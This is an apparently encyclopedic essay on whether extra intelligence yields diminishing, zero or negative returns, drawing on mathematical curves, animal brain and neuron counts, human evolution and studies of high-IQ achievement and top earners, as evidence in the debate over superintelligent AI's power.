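# Diminishing, zero and negative returns to intelligence: how much more a more intelligent agent can do

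## Diminishing, zero and negative returns: what the words mean

The return to an input is what someone gets out of using more of it. Economists have long measured returns to labour, land and capital. Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the phrase for mental ability: returns to intelligence are the gains an agent makes by becoming more intelligent. The phrase matters most in the dispute over whether a machine far more intelligent than any person would also be far more powerful. Many of those who doubt it say that intelligence has diminishing returns. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning ability yields less and less in real-world domains, and that computing power alone is therefore unlikely to give a machine the "near-omniscient power" that scenarios of human extinction assume. The political commentator Richard Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer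 Overthrow the CCP?*, names the neglect of diminishing returns as the biggest problem with the case for such a catastrophe. (The paperclip maximizer is a well-known imaginary AI, built to make as many paperclips as it can; the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.)

Such doubts can rest on any of three claims, some much stronger than others. Returns diminish if each further unit of intelligence still helps, but by less than the unit before. They are zero if further units change nothing, because the agent has already reached the best result the task allows or because something else limits the result. They are negative if further units make the result worse. Even if a sceptic shows that returns diminish, the gains can still add up to a large total.

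### Intelligence, power and two kinds of return

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, compares many definitions and settles on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts towards goals, such as a person, an animal or a program. Taken literally, this definition makes the dispute trivial, because an agent that is better at achieving goals is more powerful by definition. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, notes this problem in passing. For there to be anything to find out, intelligence (or cognitive ability) has to mean something narrower, namely how well an agent learns, reasons and solves problems across many tasks.

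Practical power is how far an agent can bring about the outcomes it aims at. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites a formal definition by Turner and colleagues, in which power is the future value an agent could attain, averaged over many possible goals. Averaging over goals means that an agent doesn't count as powerful just because its surroundings happen to suit one of them.

The total return to an input is everything the agent gains from having it. The marginal return is the extra gain from one more unit. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, urged people to think about the "marginal returns to intelligence". He explained the idea with an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring another pilot does little good. The marginal return to pilots in that air force is near zero, but their total return is enormous, because no plane could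 fly without them.

### Four curves

Suppose some input, such as computing power, brain cells or hours of study, rises from 1 to 1,000. The result might follow any of these four curves, among many others.

| Result for an input x | x = 1 | x = 10 | x = 100 | x = 1,000 | Last step, 999 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm: log₁₀ x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | +0.0004 |
| Square root: √x | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | +0.016 |
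| Levelling off: 10x / (x + 10) | 0.9 | 5 | 9.1 | 9.9 | +0.0001 |
| Rise and fall: 2,000x / (x² + 10,000) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 10 | 2.0 | −0.002 |

The logarithm and the square root have diminishing returns at every input. The step from 1 to 2 adds 0.30 to the logarithm and 0.41 to the square root, and each later step of the same size adds less. Neither has an upper bound, however. The logarithm reaches any result N at an input of 10 to the power N, and the square root reaches it at N squared. Doubling the result at the right-hand edge of the table takes an input of 4,000 for the square root and a million for the logarithm.

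The levelling-off curve has a ceiling of 10. Its marginal return never reaches zero, but beyond an input of a few hundred it is too small to measure in practice. The rise-and-fall curve peaks at an input of 100, and each unit after that reduces output.

Over inputs from 1 to 50, all four curves rise, and each step adds less than the one before. Data from that range would show diminishing returns, but not whether the curve keeps rising, stops rising or turns down beyond it.

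Diminishing returns per unit of input also need not slow progress over time, because the input may be growing. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. A result that rises with the logarithm of effective compute would then gain the same amount every year for as long as this growth lasts.

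Negative returns are odder than the other two kinds, since an agent that gains an option can usually ignore it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that if the environment and the goal stay fixed, and the agent keeps all its old plans with the same value and resource requirements, then adding new plans cannot lower the best result it could attain. The best result may not improve, though, and the agent may choose badly from the larger set. So where more thinking leads to worse results, either one of those conditions must have failed or the agent must have picked a worse plan than one it already had. A condition fails, for example, if the thinking uses up resources or if something in the environment, such as other people, reacts to it.

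### The choice of scale

The square root of x bends downwards when plotted against x. If we plot it against the base-10 logarithm of x instead, the inputs 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 become 0, 1, 2 and 3. The results are still 1, 3.2, 10 and 31.6, but the gains per unit are now 2.2, 6.8 and 21.6, so the curve bends upwards. Changing only the scale of the input has turned diminishing returns into increasing returns.

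The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even if everyone agreed on how to order AI systems from least to most intelligent, it would still be unclear which numbers to give them, and that the same progress can show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another. One of his examples is Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength. He thinks this problem is much less widely recognised than the older dispute over what intelligence is.

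Relabelling cannot change whether a curve rises, stays flat or falls. Let f(x) be the result and h(x) a new scale for the input that always rises with x. By the chain rule, the slope of the result against the new scale is f′(x) / h′(x). Since h′(x) is positive, this slope has the same sign as f′(x). The same is true of new scales for the result, provided that they still rank every better result above every worse one. The maximum value may change, however. Ord imagines a machine whose success rate climbs to 100 per cent while its mean time between failures, which measures the same improvement, goes to infinity. On either scale, the machine ends up with nothing left to gain at that task.

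IQ is a poor scale for this debate. Test makers rank people by their answers, then space out the scores to form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who scores 130 did better than about 98 people in 100, but that doesn't mean they have 30 per cent more of anything. The scale also runs out quickly, since a score of 200 would mark one person in some 76 billion. In a passage that MIRI quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that if we learned a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. If gains seem to shrink above an IQ of 120, extra intelligence may really help less, or the pattern may come from how IQ points are spaced.

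Researchers have proposed scales that do not depend on ranking people, and these differ in shape too. Genewein and colleagues use Legg and Hutter's scale, which measures an agent's average performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer can run. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) measures ability in bits, from zero to infinity. The difficulty of a problem on this scale is roughly the logarithm of the work that a systematic search for its solution would take, so each extra bit doubles the search. If an AI gained ten bits every year, its score would rise steadily, while the search effort corresponding to that score would multiply by 1,024 each year.

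The claim that "intelligence has diminishing returns" therefore means little unless the speaker names the scale. Claims of zero or negative returns do not need a named scale, which also makes them harder to establish.

### From resources to power

Three relationships hide behind the phrase "returns to intelligence", and arguments often slide from one to another.

One link runs from resources to intelligence, or how much ability an agent gains from more computing power, data, brain tissue or research effort. *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be "Easy"?*, a post on an online forum, predicts that these returns shrink fast around and just beyond the human level. The AI researcher François Chollet makes a stronger claim in posts that Asia Times quotes. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value, and compares raising it to "making the ball rounder", where at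 some point the ball is round enough that further work hardly matters. He grants that individual people fall a little short of the optimum, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed.

Another runs from intelligence to performance, meaning how much better an abler agent does at a given task. Exams and games measure this.

The last link is from performance to power. An agent may do very well at every task it is given and still change little, because the outcome also depends on things that thinking does not supply. Davis's objection that more intelligence need not bring correspondingly more power concerns this link, as do the bottlenecks that economists study. Amodei lists five such limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaotic systems, human rules and habits, and physical laws. He expects intelligent agents to find ways around many of these in time, but not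 around the laws of physics.

Diminishing returns at one link in the chain may be offset at the next. Suppose ability grows with the logarithm of computing power, so that a thousandfold increase in computing power adds three units of ability. If each unit doubles the amount of work the agent gets done, the thousandfold increase yields eight times as much work. If each unit multiplies the work by ten, it yields a thousand times as much, and returns from end to end do not diminish. But if any link has zero returns, adding more at the start of the chain adds nothing at the end, whatever the other links are like.

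Measuring end to end, from computing power to finished work, also avoids the need to agree on a unit of intelligence, because both come in units that people can count.

### One task and many tasks

Psychologists who design tests describe success on a single question with an S-shaped curve. In the version that *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) sets out, the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

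where θ is the ability of the person or system, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. With a set to 1, raising ability from six units below the difficulty to four units below lifts the chance of success from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent. Two more units in the middle, from one below to one above, lift it from 27 to 73 per cent. Going from four units above to six above adds about a point and a half again. The larger a is, the more the curve resembles a single step, flat on both sides.

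Hanania gives two reasons why extra intelligence might not help, which correspond to the two ends of this curve. The first is that some problems are too easy. Perhaps a person needs an IQ of 95 to understand that 5 × 5 = 25, and anything above that adds nothing. The second is that some problems are too hard. Someone with an IQ of 120 will give a more sensible answer than someone with an IQ of 80 about how the United States could bring democracy to China, but Hanania doubts that 160 improves much on 120, and he thinks the same of predicting world GDP in 2250. He suspects that most problems are either too easy or too hard, and that people overlook this because they care so much about the narrow band of things that only some humans can do.

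He calls both cases diminishing returns. That is fair for the easy problems, until the returns reach zero. For the hard problems, though, the S-shaped curve is bending upwards, so each unit of ability adds more than the last. An agent that kept improving would reach the steep part, unless the problem were impossible or the information needed for an answer did not exist, which may well be true of GDP in 2250. But on the flat part at the bottom of the curve, a very hard problem and an impossible one look the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* when they estimated the difficulty of standard tests for AI. Nearly all the scores on the newest tests lay on that flat part, and they judged that their method probably overstated the difficulty of those tests.

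Which problems fall into Hanania's two groups also depends on who is trying to solve them. In his examples, "too hard" means too hard for people with IQs up to 160, and a more able agent would have a different narrow band.

Success over many tasks can keep rising with ability even where the curve for one of them is flat. Suppose ten tasks have difficulties of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and an agent nearly always fails a task when its ability is below the difficulty and nearly always succeeds when it is above. Each task's curve is then very steep near its difficulty and flat almost everywhere else. But as an agent's ability rises from 0.5 to 10.5, it solves one more task with each unit gained. The total rises in a straight line because the difficulties are evenly spaced. Returns would diminish if the gaps widened as tasks got harder, and increase if the gaps narrowed. The value of the tasks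 also matters, since one hard task may be worth more than all the easy ones.

Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They fitted S-shaped curves to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 tests. Scores on single tests levelled off quickly, often within months of the test's release. GPT-2, an early language model, and its weaker predecessor GPT would both score zero on a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much the better model. Two strong recent models would both come close to full marks on an easy test called WinoGrande. When they combined the tests into one scale, the leading models' scores rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly in a straight line. The finding that leading models kept improving while scores on single tests levelled off doesn't depend on this scale, but the straight line does, because the scale rests on the choice of an S-shaped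 curve and on the assumption that one number can sum up a model's ability.

*Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) analysed an exam in which the curves for all but three of the marked items were largely flat. Almost every student solved some of the items, and almost none solved others. This doesn't show that ability in calculus makes no difference.

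In a follow-up to his essay, Hanania printed related points from two readers. One wrote that he was already clever enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, but that a machine a million times faster would still beat him if they had to play a million games in a week. The other thought that returns would differ "domain by domain", and that even a being with an IQ of 1,000 could not solve the three-body problem, the chaotic motion of three objects under gravity, but might do very well running a hedge fund.

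### "Bounded, therefore harmless"

Showing that a limit exists does not show how high it is. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Harmless supernova fallacy*, collected several arguments that skip the second step. One, which he called "bounded, therefore harmless", is that a supernova cannot be infinitely energetic, because that would break the laws of physics, so a flame-retardant jumpsuit is enough protection. According to the version of the entry on the forum LessWrong, *Harmless supernova*, the mistake is to treat "infinite" and "harmless" as the only two possibilities.

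The same mistake is easy to make about intelligence, because its limits are real. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligent AI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". They list the speed of light, the energy that computation needs, experiments that have to run in real time, and problems that no computer can solve. They add that such limits are of little help in predicting whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. MIRI replies to Davis that human power has important limits too, and humans still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees.

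The lack of a ceiling also doesn't show that gains are large. In the table of four curves, the logarithm can grow without end, but it gains only 3 as the input goes from 1 to 1,000. The levelling-off curve gains 9 over the same range, even though it can never reach 10. The logarithm does not catch up until the input reaches about ten billion.

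## Brain size in animals and humans

Humans have far more power over their surroundings than any other animal, and most people attribute this to intelligence. In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity produced this gain. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of the book, Davis (2014) replied that the much larger increase before humans evolved had no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligent computer to compare to us as we compare to a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant compared to a mouse, with a far larger brain and little extra power.

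If a long period of brain growth brought little power and a short one at the end brought a great deal, returns increased along the way. Davis's point about the earlier growth therefore doesn't describe diminishing returns, but it does count against any simple rule for how much power a given increase in brain size brings.

In MIRI's reply to Davis, Rob Bensinger thought the elephant was the wrong comparison, because Bostrom had much larger advantages in mind, such as speed. Bostrom considered a millionfold speed-up over the brain physically possible, because light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals and transistors switch more than a million times as often as neurons fire. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would do about 114 years' worth of thinking in an hour.

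Davis had already objected that a faster machine only saves time, since a machine ten times slower can do the same things if we wait ten times as long. That is true, but competitors don't usually wait. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a post on an online forum, describes a hypothetical company with a potion that makes its staff work ten times faster, and predicts that the company will take over the world unless a rival gets hold of the potion.

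Faster thinking helps less when much of a project's time goes to other things. Suppose a project needs nine years of thought and one year of experiments that nobody can hurry. A millionfold speed-up cuts the nine years to about five minutes, but the experiments still take a year, so the project finishes only ten times sooner. The returns to any further speed-up are practically zero. Bensinger accepts in a footnote that if a discovery requires a giant particle accelerator, building the accelerator may matter more than how fast anyone thinks.

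It is hard to say how common such cases are. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) observes that most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which implies that the researchers are the bottleneck. Astronomers and particle physicists, however, schedule every minute on their instruments, and Yudkowsky thinks that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be limited by telescope time. By this test, thinking limits most research at present. If researchers thought a million times faster, slow experiments would hold up many more fields.

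### Counting neurons

The elephant is also a poor example of a larger human-like brain. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, cut half the brain of one African elephant into 381 pieces, broke down the tissue until only loose cell nuclei remained, counted the neurons in samples and doubled the total. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, did the same for a whale. The table compares their results with the usual figures for humans.

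| | Brain mass | All neurons | Neurons in the cerebellum | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 54 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 69 billion | 16.3 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect that these neurons help control the trunk, which has no bones or joints and can bend in any direction. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain on which reasoning and planning depend, weighs twice as much as a human's but has a third as many neurons.

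Brain mass alone is therefore a poor guide to how many neurons a brain has or what they do. Brain size relative to body size, another popular measure, is no better a guide. By that measure, capuchin monkeys rank above the great apes, although the apes behave more flexibly.

If we rank animals by cortical neurons instead, humans come first, with an estimated 16 billion. Gorillas and orangutans have an estimated 9 billion, chimpanzees 8 billion, and macaques and baboons between 1 and 3 billion. This order roughly fits how clever people believe these animals are. It explains why elephants don't outthink us, but it doesn't answer Davis, who compared elephants with mice. An elephant has far more cortical neurons than a mouse, and more than a macaque, but not much more power than either. If cortical neurons are the right measure, power stayed low up to 9 billion and was enormous at 16 billion.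 With only one species at the top of the range, nobody can tell how power changes between 9 and 16 billion neurons, or beyond 16 billion.

Counts of human neurons are uncertain. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced the usual figure of 86 billion to the brains of four men. A later study of five women, using the same method, gave an average of 67 billion. He concludes that the true average could be anywhere from about 61 to 99 billion. Among the five women, the lightest brain (1,014 grams) had about 72 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 grams) about 63 billion. For the human cortex, *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Even the lowest is well above the elephant's 5.6 billion, though not far above the gorilla's 9 billion.

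Earlier studies, which used a different counting method, estimated that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons and the pilot whale more than 37 billion, over twice the human number. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues believe those studies sampled too little tissue. If the older counts are right, humans do not lead in cortical neurons either.

The link between neuron numbers and ability is also disputed. Breeding for larger brains seems to have improved cognitive performance in guppies, according to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), but a study of laboratory mice found no link between neuron numbers and performance.

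### Why the human brain grew

The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better organisation, because evolution would not have needed five million years just to enlarge an organ. He takes the fact that the brain did not have to become a hundred times larger as evidence against the view that steady gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware. This evidence is weak because a fourfold increase is two doublings, and nobody can say how many steps in intelligence separate a chimpanzee from a human.

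Yudkowsky next considers the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. If an extra calorie did more good in the immune system than in the brain, animals that used it there would leave more descendants, and selection would shift energy to the immune system until the two gains were equal. A mutation might then let the brain do the same work on 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting after switching to more efficient bulbs. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concludes that improvements in the brain's organisation raised the marginal return on its size, and that extra thinking still brought significant benefits.

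Some algebra shows how much follows from this. Let x be the size of the brain, e the thinking done by each unit of it, B the benefit of that thinking in surviving offspring, and c the cost of each unit in the same currency. Selection settles at the size where one more unit brings in exactly what it costs:

e · B′(ex) = c

If B is a square root, doubling the efficiency e doubles the best brain size. If B is a logarithm, efficiency doesn't affect the best size. If B levels off like 10x / (x + 10), greater efficiency reduces the best size once the benefit is more than halfway to its ceiling. So if efficiency alone made our ancestors' brains grow, the returns to thinking may have diminished the whole time, but they must have diminished more slowly than they would under a logarithm.

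The rival explanation is that c, the burden of each unit of brain, fell. If c fell to a quarter of its earlier value, the best brain size would quadruple even with a logarithmic benefit. There are good reasons to think c did fall. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) describes one theory, that richer food allowed the gut to shrink and left more energy for the brain. Another theory credits cooking, because cooked food yields more calories. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* (2024) reports that a gorilla has to eat for about eight hours a day to meet its brain's energy needs, and dates the first use of fire to about 1.5 million years ago. Cooking also takes some intelligence, so a rising benefit and a falling c could have driven each other.

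Some biologists also reject Yudkowsky's premise that organisation made most of the difference. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (2021) describes the human brain as more or less a scaled-up primate brain, produced by a few genetic changes that prolonged the rapid growth of the foetal brain. If so, most of the difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees came from having about twice as many cortical neurons, which would be a very high return on size. An energy shortage would then explain why the larger brain took so long to evolve.

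Returns to intelligence cannot have been zero at the size of an ape's brain, whether the benefits of a larger brain grew or its drawbacks shrank. If more thinking had brought no benefit, selection would not have favoured a larger brain, however small its drawbacks.

Human brains seem to have stopped growing since then, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now. The width of the birth canal is one possible reason. Yudkowsky doubts that it is a hard limit and accepts that the returns may have levelled off. But these returns are measured in descendants, which are a poor guide to practical power; John von Neumann, a brilliant twentieth-century mathematician, had only one child, for example.

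### Individual brains and shared knowledge

According to Klotz, *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, developed agriculture some 290,000 years later, and built nuclear weapons 10,000 years after that. There is no sign that human brains grew over this period, so most of the human gain in power came long after the gain in brain size.

This is the best evidence for another objection to Bostrom, that humans owe their dominance to accumulated culture and not to the individual brain. Yudkowsky sets out the objection at length. There are many more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can pass on what they learn. The more of our success we credit to population and writing, the less we can credit to better brains. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that humans have already crossed, a still better brain cannot gain the same advantage again.

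Yudkowsky replies that culture and individual ability depend on each other. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. Humans may also have only just crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge, since they have to teach every child from the beginning, while AI systems could copy what they know. He admits that going from no sharing to a little may matter far more than going from a little to almost perfect sharing, but points out that the printing press came long after speech and writing and still seems to have brought enormous gains. He finds it hard to believe that a species as young as ours has already passed every important threshold.

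An example in Bensinger's reply to Davis also fits the cultural explanation. Bensinger imagines sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and thinks they might become immensely rich and powerful. That person would be no more intelligent than the people they met.

Suppose power equals ability times knowledge. A better brain then adds more power when more knowledge is available. Doubling ability from 1 to 2 adds 1 unit of power when knowledge is 1, and 1,000 units when knowledge is 1,000. A brilliant hunter-gatherer could change very little, but someone with the same brain working in a modern laboratory might change a great deal. The objection still weakens the argument from chimpanzees to superintelligent machines, because much of the gap between chimpanzees and us is not a return to individual brains. But it doesn't show that greater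 individual ability would add little now.

### What a large brain costs

Besides using energy, large brains take a long time to grow, which delays reproduction. Song and van Schaik (2025), in *Slowly but Surely*, cite comparisons across primate species in which species with brains one standard deviation larger, adjusted for body size, first reproduced 0.6 standard deviations later and had a yearly birth rate 0.5 standard deviations lower. Their maximum lifespan was only 0.2 standard deviations longer. Populations of the primates with the largest brains could barely grow even if no animal died early.

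On those figures, larger brains should have negative returns. Song and van Schaik looked for a benefit missing from the figures, using data on 18 wild primate species. They found that females in larger-brained species were much more likely to survive to breeding age. The difference already appeared in the first year of life, probably because larger-brained parents protect and feed their young better. But the sample is small, and a slower pace of life could explain some of the effect.

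Few of these drawbacks would apply to a machine, which doesn't have to be born or raised. Bensinger similarly argues that evolution would have had trouble producing the advantages Bostrom listed, so their absence in animals is weak evidence that engineers couldn't produce them.

Klotz argues more broadly that intelligence may have negative returns for the species that has it. He measures success by how long a group of organisms lasts. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. The animals that survived mass extinctions tended to be small and to eat many kinds of food, and he finds no sign that cleverness helped. Humans have developed several ways to destroy themselves, most of them in the last century, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Klotz thinks this danger is built into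 general intelligence, because the ability to make deep changes to the world outpaces the ability to predict their results.

Parts of this evidence are weaker than they look. Klotz compares horseshoe crabs, a lineage of many species, with a single species of ape. He also notes that studies of mass extinctions don't list intelligence among the traits that helped animals survive, but the studies he cites didn't test whether it helped.

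In a more recent wave of extinctions, by contrast, mammals with larger brains for their body size were more likely to survive. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate changed quickly and human hunters spread across the world. After allowing for body size and broad taxonomic group, the survivors' brains were 53 per cent larger on average. The difference fell to 14 per cent when the researchers took full account of how closely the species were related, but brain size still helped to predict which species survived. Klotz cites a study that found the opposite in living mammals, where larger-brained species were at greater risk because they breed slowly.

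His argument about self-destruction doesn't depend on any of these comparisons. He grants that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid, but thinks intelligence has so far created dangers faster than protection. He also says that 300,000 years is too short a record to settle the matter. Even if he is right, the negative returns would be to survival. A species that can wipe itself out has gained a great deal of power, though not the kind that lets it achieve what it wants.

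## Differences between people: test scores, achievement and leadership

Comparisons between species mix the effects of individual brains with those of culture. People who live in the same country at the same time share most of their culture, so comparing them is a cleaner test of how much extra intelligence helps. If it keeps helping at high levels, people with the highest test scores should achieve more than people with merely high scores.

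Many people believe that a higher IQ brings no further benefit above some threshold. Psychologists call this the threshold hypothesis, and it is a claim of zero returns. The usual version, described in Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, puts the threshold at about 120, a score that one person in eleven exceeds. Other versions put it at 100 or 130. Some people add that very high ability does harm, which would mean negative returns.

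The idea of a threshold goes back at least to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who applied it to creativity. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reports that even Guilford could not find evidence for it. Several of the later studies that found a threshold were small, and the thresholds they found differed. Larger studies found none. Supporters of the idea also cite Lewis Terman's study of gifted children, in which high childhood scores did not guarantee later eminence, but higher scores can improve the chance of eminence without guaranteeing it.

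### The top 1 per cent

Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, blame the idea's survival on badly designed research. An ordinary test cannot separate gifted teenagers from extremely gifted ones, because both get nearly every question right. Small samples contain few of either. If a study measures a common outcome, such as finishing school, one group can't do much better than another. A study that ends too early will miss most of what its subjects achieve.

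Their project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), avoids the first problem by giving children aged 13 or younger the SAT, a US university entrance exam written for students several years older. At that age, a score of 500 in mathematics put a child in the top 1 in 200, and a score of 700 in the top 1 in 10,000. If these children had taken the test at 17 or 18, nearly all of them would have scored close together at the top of the scale.

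Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent of ability, into quarters by their combined mathematics and verbal scores. More than 25 years later they compared the quarters on achievements that are rare in the general population: a doctorate (under 2 per cent of people), a patent (1 per cent), a scientific or literary publication (under 1 per cent each) and an income in the top 5 per cent. The top quarter did much better than the bottom quarter, which did far better than the general population. All the participants had an IQ of about 135 or more, so a threshold at 120 or 130 cannot explain the difference between the quarters.

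The gains continue at higher scores. Lubinski and Benbow also report on two groups of people who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, 320 from SMPY and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University. Doctorates were earned by 44 per cent of the SMPY group and 37 per cent of the Duke group, and 15 and 9 per cent respectively had at least one patent, including one person who held 43.

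The gap is smaller when the top 1 in 10,000 are compared with the rest of the top 1 per cent. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, followed up two larger groups from the top 1 per cent after four decades and found that 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university. Among the top 1 in 10,000, 7.5 per cent of the SMPY group and 4.3 per cent of the Duke group had it, so only the SMPY group was clearly ahead. However, the SMPY and Duke groups had had about ten years less to win tenure.

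*Education, intelligence, placement, and selection* (Lubinski, 2025) compares two levels of ability among 12-year-olds. Children who matched the average SAT score of older students bound for university could learn a year-long school course in three weeks, and children in the top 5 per cent could learn twice as much in that time. The first group went on to earn doctorates at 10 times the usual rate and the second at 20 times. If the usual rate is 2 per cent, the two groups' rates are 20 and 40 per cent. The increase is then 18 percentage points from the usual rate to the first group and 20 from the first group to the second, though the two differences in ability may not be equal. The gains in the doctorate rate must eventually diminish, because no group's rate can exceed 100 per cent.

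Accelerated schooling may explain some of the gap between the children in these studies and everyone else. According to a reader of the Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter, the writer Erik Hoel has objected that 95 per cent of the participants in one SMPY study had skipped grades, taken university courses early or sped up their schooling in some other way. Lubinski and Benbow themselves believe that enough of this kind of help makes an exceptional career more likely. But schooling is a less likely explanation for the gap between quarters of the top 1 per cent, unless the top quarter received much more help than the bottom one. The differences in creative achievement also remained when researchers compared people with the same level of degree from universities of similar standing.

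### Looking for a bend

SMPY covers only very able children, but *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) covers the whole range of ability. It uses four long-running studies with 48,558 participants in the United States and Britain who took ability tests when young, and compares their scores with later results in work, education, health and social life.

Brown and colleagues first fitted a straight line to each outcome, then checked whether a curve fitted better. Ability accounted for between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the variation, depending on the type of outcome. Curves explained only 0.1 percentage points more on average, and most of the few larger bends did not reappear in other samples. The study found no threshold above which ability stopped helping, and no sign that higher ability did harm. However, the lines are straight only when ability is measured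 on the IQ scale, so they don't settle whether returns diminish.

An average of 0.1 points is a blunt measure. Suppose an outcome rises in a straight line up to an IQ of 120 and then stays flat. Only 9 per cent of people score above 120, so a straight line would still fit very well, and adding the bend would improve the fit by only about 3 per cent of what the line already explained. For the outcomes most closely tied to ability, that would be about 0.8 percentage points, which should be detectable in such large samples, but it would be only 0.1 points for an outcome where ability explains 3 per cent of the variation. The study is therefore good evidence against a threshold at 120 in education and work, but weaker evidence against one for outcomes that have little to do with ability. A plateau that began at 145 would affect about 65 people in the whole sample and would be nearly impossible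 to detect.

Some outcomes fall at high ability without high scorers being worse off. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, compared the test scores of 5,858 Britons at age 10 with their finances in their forties. Most of the measures moved in only one direction as ability rose, but credit use peaked in the middle, with people at both ends of the ability range owing less. Gladstone and Barrett suggest that banks may turn away low scorers, while high scorers may earn enough not to need to borrow.

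### Top earners in Sweden

The best evidence for a plateau comes from army records. For decades Sweden tested nearly all young men for military service, and Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the test results of 59,000 men with their average wages over 11 years, centred on the age of 40. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Beyond that, it stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

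Job prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. According to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, the differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament had nothing to do with cognitive ability. Keuschnigg and colleagues conclude that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

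Keuschnigg and colleagues calculated the average ability of people at each income, whereas returns to ability depend on the average income of people at each level of ability. The two averages can behave quite differently, so this result doesn't prove that ability above 115 brings no more money. A hypothetical town of 1,000 people, with only three levels of ability and three salaries, shows how the averages can differ.

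| | People | Earning €30,000 | Earning €60,000 | Earning €200,000 | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ 100 | 800 | 720 | 72 | 8 | €34,400 |
| IQ 115 | 160 | 78 | 78 | 4 | €48,900 |
| IQ 130 | 40 | 4 | 33 | 3 | €67,500 |
| Average IQ | 103.6 | 101.6 | 111.8 | 110.0 | |

The bottom row of the table shows the same pattern as in Sweden. Average IQ rises from 102 at the lowest salary to 112 at the middle one, then falls to 110 at the highest. The last column shows average income rising faster at higher IQs. The first 15 points of IQ add €14,500 and the next 15 add €18,600. The chance of earning €200,000 also climbs, from 1 per cent to 2.5 and then 7.5 per cent.

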